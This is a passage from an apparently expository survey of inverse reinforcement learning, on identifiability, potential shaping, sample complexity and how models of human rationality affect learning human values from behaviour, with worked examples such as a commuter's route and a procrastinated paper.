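The alternative is to infer the reward and the construal together. The program calculates how likely Alice's route would be under each possible pair. Her trip for fast food is likely if she prefers fast food, but also if she prefers the bakery and thinks she can't get there, so a single trip can't show which explanation is right. If the bakery is clearly within reach on another day and she goes there, the second explanation is much better.

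Rane and colleagues tested this in small mazes where some blocks had notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred the pink goal but treated every block as solid, so they reached it in only one maze out of three. Standard IRL inferred with confidence that this person preferred the yellow goal. The program that also inferred construals correctly identified the preference for pink, as did 70% of the 100 human participants. In each of the three easier cases, at least 98% of participants were right.

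Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a program can lose by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. This expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. In the worst case, a program loses about a hundred times more reward from the same misunderstanding when the horizon is roughly ten times longer.

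The solution worked in the mazes because there was only one thing a person might have overlooked, and the researchers knew what it was. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more. Suppose someone doesn't apply for a benefit she is entitled to. She may not want it, may not have heard of it, or may have wrongly concluded that she doesn't qualify. The program can infer one of these explanations only if it is already among its candidates. It also needs a model of which features the person was using, so better features alone won't solve the problem.

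### Whether the list could ever be complete

A complete list of features for broad human values looks out of reach. Bobu and colleagues, whose own tasks involved cups and laptops, think that listing every relevant feature in advance is impossible for most real-world tasks. Abbeel and Ng suggest that even for driving, the true reward might be something like personal happiness, which is very hard to calculate from lane positions. A long list is better than a short one, but fifty more features would not have helped the commuter's program if none of them had tracked lorries after the ban.

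Learning features from data avoids having to list them by hand, but having the right information in the data may not be enough. Tien and colleagues gave a program all the information it needed to learn when a robot had successfully scratched a patient's itch. The program failed to learn this even with more data, a larger network and perfectly consistent comparisons. Its performance rose sharply when they added a single ready-made feature for whether the itch had been scratched. These were small networks with no pretraining. A current model might well recognise scratching without help, but it would have learned the concept elsewhere, not from watching people's choices.

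The harder possibility is that there is no fixed set of concepts to learn. Rane and colleagues argue that what a person can value depends on the concepts she has, and people keep forming new ones. For example, nobody in 1900 could have wanted a smaller carbon footprint. One reply is that wanting one applies an old value, not harming others, to new facts, so a machine with the old concepts and the new facts could work it out.

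That seems right about carbon footprints, but other cases are harder. The term "sexual harassment" dates only from the 1970s. Before then, many women put up with it at work, partly because they had no accepted way to say what was wrong. A program that learned from records of their behaviour might have inferred that they didn't much mind. People already valued not harming others, but that didn't settle the matter, because they disagreed about whether harassment was harmful.

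The strongest argument for optimism is that pretrained models learn from text in which people have named and argued about nearly everything they care about, and later models can learn new concepts as people write about them. When Wynn and colleagues gave their morality task to chat models in plain text, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice over the whole learning process. For concepts that people have already put into words, more data and computing power seem to supply what engineers used to specify by hand.

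But a machine can represent a concept without having learned how much weight people give it. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated several driving styles to their program, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. Both styles require the concept of a collision, and the program used the same 15 features for both, but it learned a weight on collisions of −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one.

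Wiliński and colleagues provide some evidence on whether one can simply guess the weights. They compared their learned reward with a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, using a language model to judge the results. The judge favored the learned reward for one model that had already copied the demonstrations (85.8% to 73.8%), but favored the plain average for a model from another family (75.9% to 61.8%). Because the judge has its own biases, neither result shows which weights people would have chosen.

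People therefore still have to supply the weights somehow. A program that infers them from behaviour first needs a good enough set of concepts, because a weight that makes up for a missing concept can look exactly like a real preference.

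## Which reward functions behaviour cannot tell apart

A program may be unable to work out someone's reward function even if it has all the concepts it needs, unlimited records of what she does, and a correct demonstrator model. Similarly, watching the commuter for any number of mornings could not show whether they disliked motorways or liked the river view. How much this matters depends on what the program will use the reward function for.

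### The feasible reward set

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define the feasible reward set as all the reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal:

feasible set = { R : J(π_E, R) = max_π J(π, R) }

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and J(π, R) is the total reward that policy π earns on average under R.

The reward functions that fit a person's behaviour always include the one that gives zero to everything. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell showed that for a reward function to fit, the action the person took in each state must yield at least as much total reward as every alternative. If all the totals are zero, they are equal, so this condition is always met.

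More observation doesn't get rid of the zero reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who cares about nothing might do anything, including exactly what this person did. They therefore ask only that a program be right about people who do care about something. They also don't ask it to find the units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which policy is best. (This causes trouble for anyone who wants to add two people's rewards together.)

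Random error in a person's choices helps distinguish between reward functions. If a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the motorway on 73% of mornings, her reward function can't be zero everywhere, because then she would take it on 50%. If the program also has her sensitivity β, it can calculate from the percentage how much better the motorway is for her. But many reward functions would still fit her behaviour.

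### Potential shaping

To construct that family, give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. Then change the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, γ is the discount factor. If someone passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the changes to her total reward are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

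The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided the journey ends in a state with zero potential or goes on long enough for discounting to shrink the last term to nothing. She is already in s₀, so her total changes by the same amount whatever she does next.

Every Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a given state, so the best policy stays the best. The probabilities in the Boltzmann formula don't change either, because the shift multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number.

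For example, if γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 on the motorway and 0 everywhere else, a driver gains 9 points for joining the motorway, loses 1 for each further step on it, and loses 10 for leaving. If she joins and then leaves on the next step, the discounted changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Someone who loves joining motorways and hates leaving them can therefore drive exactly like someone who is indifferent to both.

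Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy, and that any other addition to the reward might change it without further assumptions about the environment.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much freedom this leaves in a close relative of Boltzmann rationality, in which people also get some reward for varying their actions. With n states and k actions, a reward that can differ for every state and action contains n × k numbers. The person's policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one free number per state, or about 200 million for a road network the size of Google's.

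### When the junction changes

The commuter's neighbour makes the same trip but has reward A, which is −1 point per minute. At the junction, the motorway (15 minutes) is on the left and the back road (20 minutes) is on the right. Discounting hardly matters on such a short trip, so we can set the discount factor γ to 1.

Under reward D, he gets the same points as under reward A, plus 10 for turning left at the junction and minus 10 for driving down the motorway. This is equivalent to giving the motorway a potential of 10. The added points cancel, so his totals and behaviour are the same as under A.

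Then the council rebuilds the junction and the motorway is now on the right. With β at 0.2, the two rewards predict:

| | Total, left turn | Total, right turn | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, before | −15 | −20 | 0.73 |
| Reward D, before | −15 | −20 | 0.73 |
| Reward A, after | −20 | −15 | 0.27 |
| Reward D, after | −10 | −25 | 0.95 |

Under D, he can now collect the bonus for turning left without driving down the motorway. A car that had learned D would take him down the slow road nearly every morning.

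This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem that potential shaping is safe in every environment. If the program had stored the bonus as 10 points for joining the motorway, the bonus would have moved to the right turn along with the motorway, and the two rewards would still agree. But D gives the bonus for turning left. As Cao and colleagues explain, a reward that depends only on the state and action has the old environment's transitions built into it.

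### Watching the same person in several environments

Anyone who watched the neighbour after the rebuild could rule out D. Cao and colleagues worked out when two environments are enough to rule out every wrong reward. Let the environments have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and transition probabilities T₁ and T₂, and look for functions w₁ and w₂ that give each state a number and satisfy, for every state s and action a:

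w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

The sums run over next states s′. If, in every solution, w₁ or w₂ is constant across states, then the two sets of behaviour determine the reward up to an added constant. Otherwise, one can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and get the same altered reward, which would fit everything the person did.

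The two junction layouts fail this test. A reward that adds a bonus of 10 for turning either way and a penalty of 10 for driving down either road fits the neighbour's behaviour before and after the rebuild, because he always receives both and they cancel out. A third layout, in which the right turn led straight to the office, would distinguish this reward from one without the bonus and penalty, because he could then get the bonus without the penalty.

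Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a rank test that a computer can check easily. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of linearly independent columns. They give a similar condition for three or more environments.

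The environments can also differ only in the discount factor. Suppose the neighbour were so impatient that each step of delay halved a reward's value. With the old junction, he would then take the motorway on 62% of mornings under reward A and 82% under D, because D gives him the bonus at once and he incurs the penalty a step later. Comparing behaviour under different discount factors can identify the reward fully only if the actions differ enough in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues test this by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank |S| − 1.

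Researchers cannot directly set a person's patience. They could observe her on days when being tired or hungry makes her less patient, but she may also want different things on those days, and the theorem requires the reward to stay the same. They could instead observe two people with different amounts of patience, provided they have the same reward. That is a reasonable assumption about two drivers who just want to get to work, but a much worse one about what two people want from their lives.

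Amin and Singh considered what an experimenter with complete control over the environment could learn by watching someone who always acts optimally. First, the experimenter offers her choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until the best and worst are known. Then, for every other state, she chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The odds at which she is indifferent show how good that state is. Each experiment can test many states at once, so fewer than 50 would be enough to place a million states to within 1% of the range between worst and best.

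But for a whole life, someone would have to offer her a gamble between the best and worst situations she could ever be in, and then carry it out. Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic. They also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only move the walls of a simulated maze. When the program watched behaviour in just one maze, its estimate of some square's reward was off by more than 5 points on average, even with the best combination of maze and settings. The largest reward was 10.

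Some natural experiments occur when people move abroad, lose their jobs or live through changes in the law. Watching people through these changes reveals more about what they want than watching them in a stable routine. But such changes are few, nobody chose them for what they would reveal, and moving abroad may itself change what a person wants.

Some parts of the reward cannot be identified from behaviour, however many environments there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, then no number of experts can identify the reward. For example, a farmer's choices might show whether she thinks rain is good for her crops, but not whether she simply enjoys it, because she can't make it rain more. Much of what people care about is also beyond any one person's influence, including whether strangers far away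 are happy.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

Another way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends only on which state a person is in, and not on what she does there. A single environment can then be enough. Cao and colleagues show that if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and some such reward fits the behaviour, then that reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if she could reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

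This would rule out a bonus for turning left. But people care about their actions as well as the results. Someone may refuse to lie even if lying would lead to a better outcome. An engineer could add "has lied" to the description of the state, but would have to know beforehand that lying mattered.

Rolland and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The weights are easier to identify when there are fewer features, but a program with the wrong features can find a unique answer that is wrong, as happened with the commuter's lorries.

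When the features are unknown, one can still assume that there are few of them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because it can arise at every step. One of its methods looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, which means finding a matrix of low rank. This is hard to do exactly, so the method solves an easier approximation.

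Shehab and colleagues' other method assumes sparsity, which means the reward seldom changes. It works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period as far as a single reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible reward changes.

The sparsity assumption might suit someone whose priorities change when she has a child and again when she retires, but it would be a much worse fit for someone whose politics drift over forty years. The low-rank assumption would require a few underlying concerns to account for everything a person wants, which may be true. But a person's behaviour alone can't confirm either assumption, because the simplest reward function and the more complicated ones explain it equally well.

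### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

An IRL program often doesn't need to identify the right reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare what the data leave undetermined with what the user needs to know. The ambiguity is harmful if rewards that fit the data give different results in the setting where the program will use them, and harmless otherwise.

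For a fixed task, this ambiguity in the reward is mostly harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) proves that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the environment stays the same, every reward that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as her true reward. Someone who wants a route through today's roads can therefore ignore all 200 million numbers that behaviour leaves undetermined.

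The guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator who always acts optimally. If she shows every action she considers best, the reward functions that fit her behaviour agree on which policies are best but may disagree about the rest. This matters if the program can't find the best policy and has to use one that only looks good. If the program assumes only that each action she took was among the best, a reward of zero everywhere also fits, and a car that planned with that reward might drive her to any destination.

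Broad use is different because the effects of actions change. Suppose turning onto the motorway leads to a clear road nine times in ten and a jam once in ten, and the neighbour loses 30 points in a jam. He then loses 3 points per turn on average. A reward function that takes away 5 points for a clear road and gives him 15 for a jam has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. If traffic grows until half of all mornings are jammed, he loses 15 points on average under the first reward function but gains 5 under the second.

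Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average rewards one assigns to the state-action pairs whose effects have changed, some reward function has those averages and still fits all the old behaviour. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a program would learn that people love traffic jams. Learning programs are biased towards some rewards over others, and a sensible bias would exclude that one. People face the same ambiguity about each other and often manage well, probably because they assume that others are a lot like themselves. But Skalse and colleagues note that when the new situation has very little in common with the old one, the learned reward depends mostly on the program's built-in biases. A machine with broad values would have to act in many situations like that.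 It might also be able to change things that no demonstrator could, such as the weather, and would then need to know whether the farmer enjoys rain.

Another option is to ask people. The neighbour could say that he gets no pleasure from turning left. Skalse and colleagues show that enough comparisons between short pieces of behaviour would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, assuming that people's errors in comparing them follow the Boltzmann pattern. This would settle the case of the jams, since both outcomes already occur, but not the reward for outcomes that are impossible now and could become possible later.

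If harmful ambiguity remains, a program still has to choose what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. The first group picks any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. The second chooses the policy that loses least in the worst case, and the third chooses the policy that loses least on average.

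After the council rebuilds the junction, a car that can't distinguish reward A from reward D can turn left and lose 5 points if A is right, or turn right and lose 15 if D is right. Both the worst-case method and a plain average choose left, although the neighbour's actual reward is A. If the bonus and penalty in D were 4 points each instead of 10, turning right would lose only 3, and both methods would choose right. The choice therefore depends on how large a bonus the engineer allows in the possible rewards, and the neighbour's behaviour before the rebuild provides no evidence about how large it should be.

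Lazzati and Metelli found a related problem in the usual average, which treats all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely. This makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any behaviour. They propose new averages that remove this bias by making every policy equally likely in advance. But that isn't obviously the right starting point for human values, since nobody would want most of the ways a person could live.

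## How many demonstrations a more complex reward needs

Even if behaviour could identify the right reward, a program has to work from a limited number of demonstrations. The commuter drives to work about 250 times a year, and few people would let a machine watch them for decades before it became useful. Whether a program can still learn broad values depends on how quickly the number of demonstrations it needs grows as rewards become more complex.

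### Demonstrations and exploration

A method's sample complexity is the amount of data it needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Researchers usually write ε for the largest error they will accept and δ for the chance of exceeding it. If δ is 0.05, the error must stay within ε at least 95% of the time.

IRL uses two kinds of data, and each has its own sample complexity. The person provides demonstrations, which are the only data that show what she wants. The learner generates exploration episodes by trying out actions to find out where they lead. For the commuter, a demonstration is a morning when she drives to work, while an exploration episode might be a trip by a test car to find out how often the motorway jams. Only her own drives can show that she dislikes lorries, however many test trips the learner makes.

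A result about demonstration data often doesn't apply to data from exploration, and vice versa. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists several proven minimums for the number of demonstrations, and notes that most of them leave open how much exploration a learner needs.

### One odd restaurant

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that to learn this set accurately, a program must observe a number of choices that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This is true even if the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in known features, the person always makes the same choice in the same state, and the program can ask what she would do in any state.

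The proof compares two diners, Anna and Ben, who behave almost identically. Each evening they eat at a random one of a city's S restaurants, each of which serves one vegetarian dish and one meat dish. The only feature is whether a dish is vegetarian, so the reward has a single weight, w. Anna always orders the vegetarian dish, which fits any w of zero or more. Ben does the same except at one restaurant, where he orders the meat. That choice fits only if w is zero or less, so only w = 0 explains all his choices, which would mean he doesn't care which dish he eats.

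To tell Anna from Ben, the program has to find the odd restaurant or check enough of the others to be fairly sure there isn't one. In a city with ten times as many restaurants, it needs about ten times as many checks, even though it still has only one weight to learn.

It helps to assume that people make similar choices in similar states, because one observation then covers a whole neighbourhood of states. But if thirty measurements describe a situation and each is split into just "high" and "low", there are more than a billion neighbourhoods. Assuming that similar states have similar features doesn't help, because the odd restaurant may look just like its neighbours.

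Nobody who saw Ben order lamb once would conclude that he is indifferent to food. If w is 1, he earns the maximum everywhere except at the one odd restaurant, so his average is 1/S below the best possible, or 0.001 in a city with 1,000 restaurants. The feasible set still excludes this reward, just as it excludes one under which he hates vegetables.

### Judging how well a reward fits

Lazzati and colleagues therefore proposed a less strict goal. The program takes a candidate reward R and measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under it:

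C(R) = max_π J(π, R) − J(π_E, R)

Rewards in the feasible set score zero, and higher scores mean that a reward is less compatible with the demonstrations.

In the paper's example, a woman can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, which are worth 1, 0.99 and −1 to her. She always eats the muffin. A reward that slightly favours the cake scores only 0.01, while one that puts the soup far above the other two gets 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards. But a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01. Because she only eats the muffin, her behaviour doesn't show how she ranks the cake and the soup. Compatibility reduces how much data a program needs, but it doesn't make the right reward easier to identify.

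Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the demonstrations. It then averages the demonstrator's feature totals and multiplies them by a candidate reward's weights to estimate what she earns under that reward. It uses the exploration data to estimate what the best policy would earn. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold, it accepts the reward.

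When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, the following amounts of data are enough:

demonstrations: Õ( H³ · d · log(1/δ) / ε² )

exploration episodes: Õ( H⁵ · d · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² )

H is the horizon, and Õ means the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Neither bound includes the number of states, because the program only has to estimate d averages, however many states they summarise. Similarly, an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

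If the horizon becomes ten times longer, the bound on demonstrations grows by a factor of 1,000 and the bound on exploration by a factor of 100,000. Part of this growth arises because ε, the permitted error, stays fixed while the total reward at stake grows. If ε grew in proportion to the horizon, the factors would be 10 and 1,000.

Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the linear assumptions are too strong for many real problems. If only the reward is linear, the bound on demonstrations stays the same, but the exploration needed again grows with the number of states, and they prove that no method can avoid this. This is less of a problem for learning values, because a machine can learn how the world works from many sources besides the person whose values it is learning. Their paper *Reward Compatibility* extends the algorithm to demonstrators who fall short of optimal by a known amount,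 with the same growth in exploration.

### Thirty yes-or-no properties

Thirty yes-or-no properties of a situation, such as whether someone gets hurt and whether they agreed to it, can combine into 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, states. A reward that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each property has only 30 weights.

But some values depend on combinations of properties. Cutting someone open is normally terrible, though it can be acceptable if a trained surgeon does it with the patient's consent. Neither the training nor the consent is enough alone. A reward that captures this needs a weight for the combination of cutting, training and consent. Thirty properties form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each could have its own weight.

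The table is based on the assumption, made only for illustration, that 1,000 demonstrations are enough for 30 weights. The number of demonstrations then grows in proportion to the number of weights, as it does in the bound for CATY-IRL when everything else stays the same.

| What the reward can depend on | Weights | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Single properties | 30 | 1,000 |
| Also pairs | 465 | 15,500 |
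| Also triples | 4,525 | About 151,000 |
| Combinations of up to seven | About 2.8 million | About 93 million |
| Every combination | About 1.07 billion | About 36 billion |

By this arithmetic, a data set the size of Google's 110 million trips would be enough for combinations of up to seven of the thirty properties. But thirty properties are too few to describe a whole life. With 300, the single properties, pairs and triples alone would need about 4.5 million weights, and learning them would take 150 million demonstrations.

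Two researchers could therefore accept the same theorems and still disagree widely about how much data broad values require. If the things people care about mostly add up, the number of states hardly affects how much data is needed. If most rules have exceptions, and those exceptions have their own exceptions, the number of weights starts to approach the number of states.

### How fast the error falls

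Methods other than CATY-IRL also need more demonstrations as the number of weights grows. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that the squared error in d weights falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also proved that no method can do much better when each action has only one possible result and the model of the demonstrator is correct. So for the same squared error, twice as many weights need about twice as many demonstrations.

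The mismatch between the learned behaviour and the demonstrator's falls just as fast, so halving it takes about twice the data. Earlier guarantees for IRL required four times the data to halve it.

These results assume that the reward is linear in known features, that the program can compute the best policy for any weights, and that different weights always lead to different behaviour. Their error measure also discounts errors in weights that have little effect on behaviour. The estimate of a preference that rarely affects what someone does now can therefore remain badly wrong while the measured error is small.

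Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens without a short list of weights. They assume only that the value of each action changes smoothly with d continuous measurements of the situation. The squared error then falls roughly as:

N^(−2q / (2q + d))

N is the number of recorded steps and q measures smoothness. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. However, the rate is for estimating one standard reward chosen from those that fit the recorded steps, which may not be the person's own reward.

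When q is 1, a small change in the situation has at most a proportionally small effect on the reward. Halving the squared error then takes about 6 times as much data with three measurements, and 65,536 times as much with thirty. If q were 15, thirty measurements would need only four times as much data, but the reward could change only very gradually. Many human values change sharply. For example, whether a patient agreed to an operation makes a large difference, even if everything else is the same.

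### Knowing when to stop

Worst-case bounds can be far higher than the number of demonstrations a robot needs in practice. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) presents a test that a robot can run after each demonstration. The robot samples rewards in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations. For each one, it calculates how much its current policy would lose compared with the best policy, as a share of what random behaviour would lose. It stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident that this loss has at least a 95% probability of being below a chosen threshold.

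In a five-by-five grid with four features, the robot's upper estimate of its loss came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues also calculated how many demonstrations older guarantees would have required to keep the loss below 10% in similar grids. Abbeel and Ng's required about 1.6 million, and a later one by Syed and Schapire required about 3.7 million.

A variant of the test, based on improvement over an existing policy, needed only about six demonstrations in two environments with infinitely many, continuous states. This is good evidence that the number of states can be irrelevant when the reward is simple.

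Eleven volunteers then taught the robot in a grid and a driving simulator. The robot stopped after seeing choices in about a quarter of the states, over 60% fewer than in the comparable simulations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative examples, whereas the simulations used randomly chosen states. The test also worked despite mistakes, which made up 14% of the volunteers' choices in the grid.

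But the test compares only rewards that the robot can represent, and it assumes that the robot and the person use the same features. The commuter's program, which couldn't count lorries, would have passed the test at any time before the lorry ban.

### Whether broad values have enough structure

The theorem about the feasible set is a weak reason for pessimism about learning broad values, because a machine can be useful without meeting its standard, which is so strict that one unusual dinner changes the answer. The number of possible combinations is a better reason, particularly because larger combinations are also rarer.

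Suppose each property is present in one demonstration in ten, independently of the others. Any three will then occur together once in 1,000 demonstrations, and any five once in 100,000. Lazzati and Metelli give a guarantee for learning their average of the rewards that fit. When the demonstrator always acts optimally, the number of demonstrations it requires is:

log(number of situations / δ) / p

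Here p is the probability that a demonstration includes the rarest situation the person gets into. With 100 situations and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 7,600 demonstrations if the rarest situation appears in one of every 1,000 demonstrations, and 760,000 if it appears in one of every 100,000.

Learning from people who make mistakes takes more demonstrations. As *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, observing a perfectly rational person once in each state is enough to determine the best policy, but earlier theory relied on people being perfectly rational. If the demonstrator makes random errors, the number of demonstrations in Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee grows by a further factor of at least 16/(ε² · π_min), where π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action. If ε is 0.5 and π_min is 0.05, that factor is 1,280.

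If the machine faces the same mix of situations as the person did, rare combinations contribute little to the average loss, so it can be wrong about them and still do well. If it is used more widely, a combination that was rare in her life may be common, and errors on it would then matter more.

The optimist's better reply is that programs can start with some knowledge of the reward. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves a minimum number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. Suppose each of the 4,525 weights for singles, pairs and triples could take ten values. The natural logarithm of the number of candidates would be about 10,400. If the program knows that only fifty of the weights matter, but not which fifty, the logarithm falls to about 390. A lower minimum doesn't guarantee that any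 method will reach it, but it makes it possible that far fewer demonstrations would be enough.

Pretraining already reduces the number of demonstrations needed in robotics. *FOMI* (2026) describes a handheld way of teaching robots tasks that involve a lot of contact. A pretrained robot model succeeded 42.0% of the time on average with 25 handheld demonstrations per task, 59.1% with 50, and 78.4% with 100, which took about an hour to collect. With 25 demonstrations recorded by remote control of the robot itself, it succeeded 70.5% of the time. These robots learned to imitate rather than infer rewards, so pretraining may not reduce the number of demonstrations as much for IRL. Each task also needed its own demonstrations.

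Prior assumptions reduce the data needed only by excluding possibilities, and the correct one may be among those excluded. A program built to treat values as a simple sum will need few demonstrations to narrow down its thirty weights, but it will still be wrong about surgery. The Google study also gives a reason to avoid assuming too much structure, since much of its improvement came from using separate numbers for individual roads.

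How much human values interact is an empirical question that these theorems don't settle. The need for data looks like a serious obstacle for a program that must discover every exception by watching what people do. It is less serious if the program can learn about exceptions in other ways, just as most people learn that surgeons need consent without watching thousands of operations.

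## Assumptions about how rationally the demonstrator acts

More demonstrations help a program only if its demonstrator model lets it interpret them correctly. If the model is bad enough, each new demonstration makes the program more confident in the wrong reward. Researchers call a mismatch between the model and people's actual behavior misspecification. Some misspecification is inevitable, because nobody has a complete theory of how people's desires lead to their actions. The question is how much harm it does, and whether it does more when a program is learning broad values than when it is learning routes to work.

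### Three models of a person

Most IRL methods assume that people act optimally, that they are Boltzmann-rational, or that they follow a third model called maximum causal entropy. Under maximum causal entropy, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for variety:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α · H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of a person's choices in a state. It is zero if she always does the same thing there and highest if she is equally likely to pick any available action. The weight α sets how much she values variety. She also values variety in her later choices, so she may prefer a junction with many turnings to one on the best route.

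Early methods such as Abbeel and Ng's required the demonstrator to outperform every alternative by a clear margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, recounts the objection that real demonstrators often do not.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from each model before a program with unlimited data goes wrong. The optimality model allows no departure. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality is much more robust. It learns a reward with the right best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. It also ranks all the other policies correctly only if she follows the formula, though it can be wrong about her sensitivity β. Maximum causal entropy falls between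 optimality and Boltzmann rationality in how much departure it allows.

A wrong β matters slightly more if variety counts as part of what the person wants. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting loss is then at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β, so halving the error cuts this upper bound to a quarter.

A skilled driver on familiar roads probably meets the Boltzmann condition. She finds out within minutes if she chose a bad route, and she takes the best route more often than any other. Someone choosing a career has little idea what most jobs are like and may choose only once or twice, so no one can observe which career they choose most often.

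Addiction is worse, because it can violate the condition directly. Suppose a woman wants to quit smoking but smokes on four evenings out of five. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that she prefers to smoke, and will assign that conclusion a higher probability every week.

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans think IRL's usual assumption that the demonstrator has full knowledge is reasonable for a narrow task, such as picking favourite photos from a display, but not for most of life. For example, if someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a program that watches her typing might infer that she intends to keep resetting them.

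### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans give a longer example about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 point on the day she does the work and gains R points for finishing, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She waits eight days and writes it on the ninth. They ran IRL on this record with two different models of the demonstrator to see what each implied about R.

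The first model assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of random error, so if she cared about the paper, she would have no reason to wait. After she had waited six days, the program assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it took. When she did finish, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed her whole record to random error.

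The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay greatly reduces how much something matters to a person, but further delay makes less and less difference. With this model, the program never became confident that Alice didn't care.

Alice could care and still wait. For example, suppose R is 2.5, the reward arrives the day after she does the work, and each day of delay reduces the reward by 0.01. Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. On the first day, working now is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.49/3 = 0.33, so she decides to work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, she faces almost the same comparison and puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and working is still worth 0.21, so she writes the paper.

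The table gives the probability of her behaviour under three explanations, with β = 10. The first two assume that she doesn't discount.

| | Hardly cares (R = 0.5) | Cares (R = 2.5) | Cares (R = 2.5), discounts hyperbolically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits on the first day | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Waits six days running | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Waits eight days, then works | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

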